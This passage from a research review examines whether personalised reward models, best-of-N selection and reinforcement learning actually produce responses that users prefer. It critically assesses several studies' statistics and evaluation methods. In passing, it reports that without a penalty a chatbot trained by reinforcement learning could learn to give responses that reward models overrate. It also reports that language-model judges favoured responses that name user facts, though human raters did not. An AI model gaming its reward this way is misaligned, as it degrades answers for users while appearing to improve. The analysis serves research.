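The method needs a lot of data from each user. When trained on half of each user's data, it lost about three quarters of its gain on headlines, and ROUGE fell slightly as the number of candidates rose from 15 to 30. It would therefore be of little use to someone who has made only ten choices.

It is also unclear whether users would prefer the selected texts. A headline can be excellent while sharing few words with the one its writer chose. A measure based on meaning ranked the methods similarly, but it too compared candidates with the user's text. When the researchers had a language model rate how well each candidate suited the user, its scores correlated with ROUGE at only 0.10. The model ranked the user's own headline about 13th out of 30 on average, so it was probably poor at recognising the user's style.

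### Forty candidates for simulated users

Barreto and colleagues got better results from best-of-N with their reward-feature model, which gives each user weights on shared scoring functions, than with a scalar model. They generated 40 responses to each UltraFeedback test prompt, 20 from each of two Gemma models. The scalar model and a reward-feature model adapted with 30 choices then each selected a response for each of 500 new simulated users. The researchers used the user's true scoring rule to judge which selection was better. The reward-feature model won more often, and its share of wins grew with the number of candidates.

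Part of that growth may come from having fewer draws. With one candidate, both models have to select the same response, so every comparison is a draw. Adding candidates makes draws rarer, which would increase the better model's share of wins even if its selections became no more reliable.

The users were also much easier to model than those in *Test-Time Personalization*. These users' tastes were consistent and had the form that the reward-feature model assumes, so the model's errors may not have clustered among the highest-scoring responses. The model also had to learn only 32 weights per user, whereas Zhang and He fine-tuned a separate reward model on each user's data alone.

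The two tests also used different standards. One compared a method with a scalar model, which is a weak baseline when users have conflicting tastes and can be beaten without finding the best of 40 responses. *Test-Time Personalization* measured how close each method came to perfect selection.

### Do benchmark scores predict better responses?

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models that do well on Personalized RewardBench also lead to better responses. They used six scalar models to steer a 0.5-billion-parameter chatbot, first by selecting the best of 16 responses and then by reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter language model scored the responses by how well they covered the points each user wanted. The Personalized RewardBench figures below are averages over the benchmark's three subjects.

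| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score, best-of-16 | Score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The original chatbot scored 0.136. Best-of-16 raised the score with every reward model, but reinforcement learning lowered it with two of them. Training with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model raised the score on lifestyle questions from 0.148 to 0.361 but lowered the score on questions about society from 0.138 to 0.022. The team used no penalty for straying from the original chatbot, so the chatbot could learn to give responses that the reward models overrated.

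The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The team reports narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these reflect the number of questions and don't make up for having so few models.

One model largely accounts for the low correlations. The smallest InternLM2 scored close to chance on the benchmark but came second with both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, though five models are too few for a firm conclusion. Ma and colleagues are much more positive, calling benchmark accuracy a "faithful predictor" of results. They emphasise measures that give extra weight to the best models, and the same model came first on the benchmark and with both methods. Their benchmark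 also had higher correlations than two earlier personalised ones, whose rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

The language model that scored the responses agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But those pairs were easy to judge because one answer in each was written to avoid the user's points. The agreement is weaker evidence that the model can detect small differences between responses from a weak chatbot.

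### When people judge the responses

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested PReF's responses on simulated users, with a language model as judge. PReF's responses beat the original model's 83% of the time after 10 answers from each user, and 85% after 20.

The study with real people had 28 volunteers according to the main text, or 25 according to the appendix. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons to learn the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response came from GPT-4o, and the other was a personalised revision of that response. The volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes.

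The researchers personalised each response by generating many revisions with different pairs of traits, such as formal and concise, and keeping the one that scored highest with the volunteer's weights. The personalised responses won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%), with ties allowed. Some volunteers preferred them almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent.

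This result is encouraging, especially since PReF learned its scoring functions entirely from simulated users. But it doesn't show that the personal weights caused the improvement. Every personalised response was a second draft, and second drafts may be better for everyone. Selecting from many revisions could also have improved the responses, even without any information about the volunteer. The researchers could have tested this by comparing the personalised responses with revisions selected using a shared scoring rule or another volunteer's weights.

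People were less impressed by personalised responses in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026). The team used a language model to infer facts about real chatbot users from their past conversations, and hired three annotators to decide which facts were relevant to new prompts. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote one response with the relevant facts and one without. For each relevant fact, the annotators rated the pair from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher ratings favoured the personalised response.

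The average rating was 3.18, and 54.6% of personalised responses did no better than the generic ones. People had chosen the relevant facts, so irrelevant facts can't easily explain this result. The language models gave the same pairs higher average ratings, between 3.41 and 4.02. Several gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with the user's interest in machine learning, but such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings.

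Zhang and colleagues also trained several kinds of reward models to predict the annotators' ratings. These reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.325. The models were probably predicting the average of three ratings, which is less noisy than one person's rating, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. By a standard formula, a fourth annotator who agreed with the others equally well would have a correlation of about 0.44 with that average, and a perfect model of what the annotators had in common could reach about 0.77. The reward models therefore probably did somewhat worse than another person would, and disagreement among annotators alone doesn't explain their errors. A shortage of data might, because the study produced only 367 averaged ratings.

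The annotators judged which responses would suit other people, the chatbot users whose conversations supplied the facts. Those users never saw the responses, and the researchers acknowledge that ideally the user should be the judge. Shenfeld and colleagues ran the only one of the five tests in which the users themselves said which response they preferred. The others relied on word overlap, a simulated user's formula, a language model with a list of requirements, or hired annotators.
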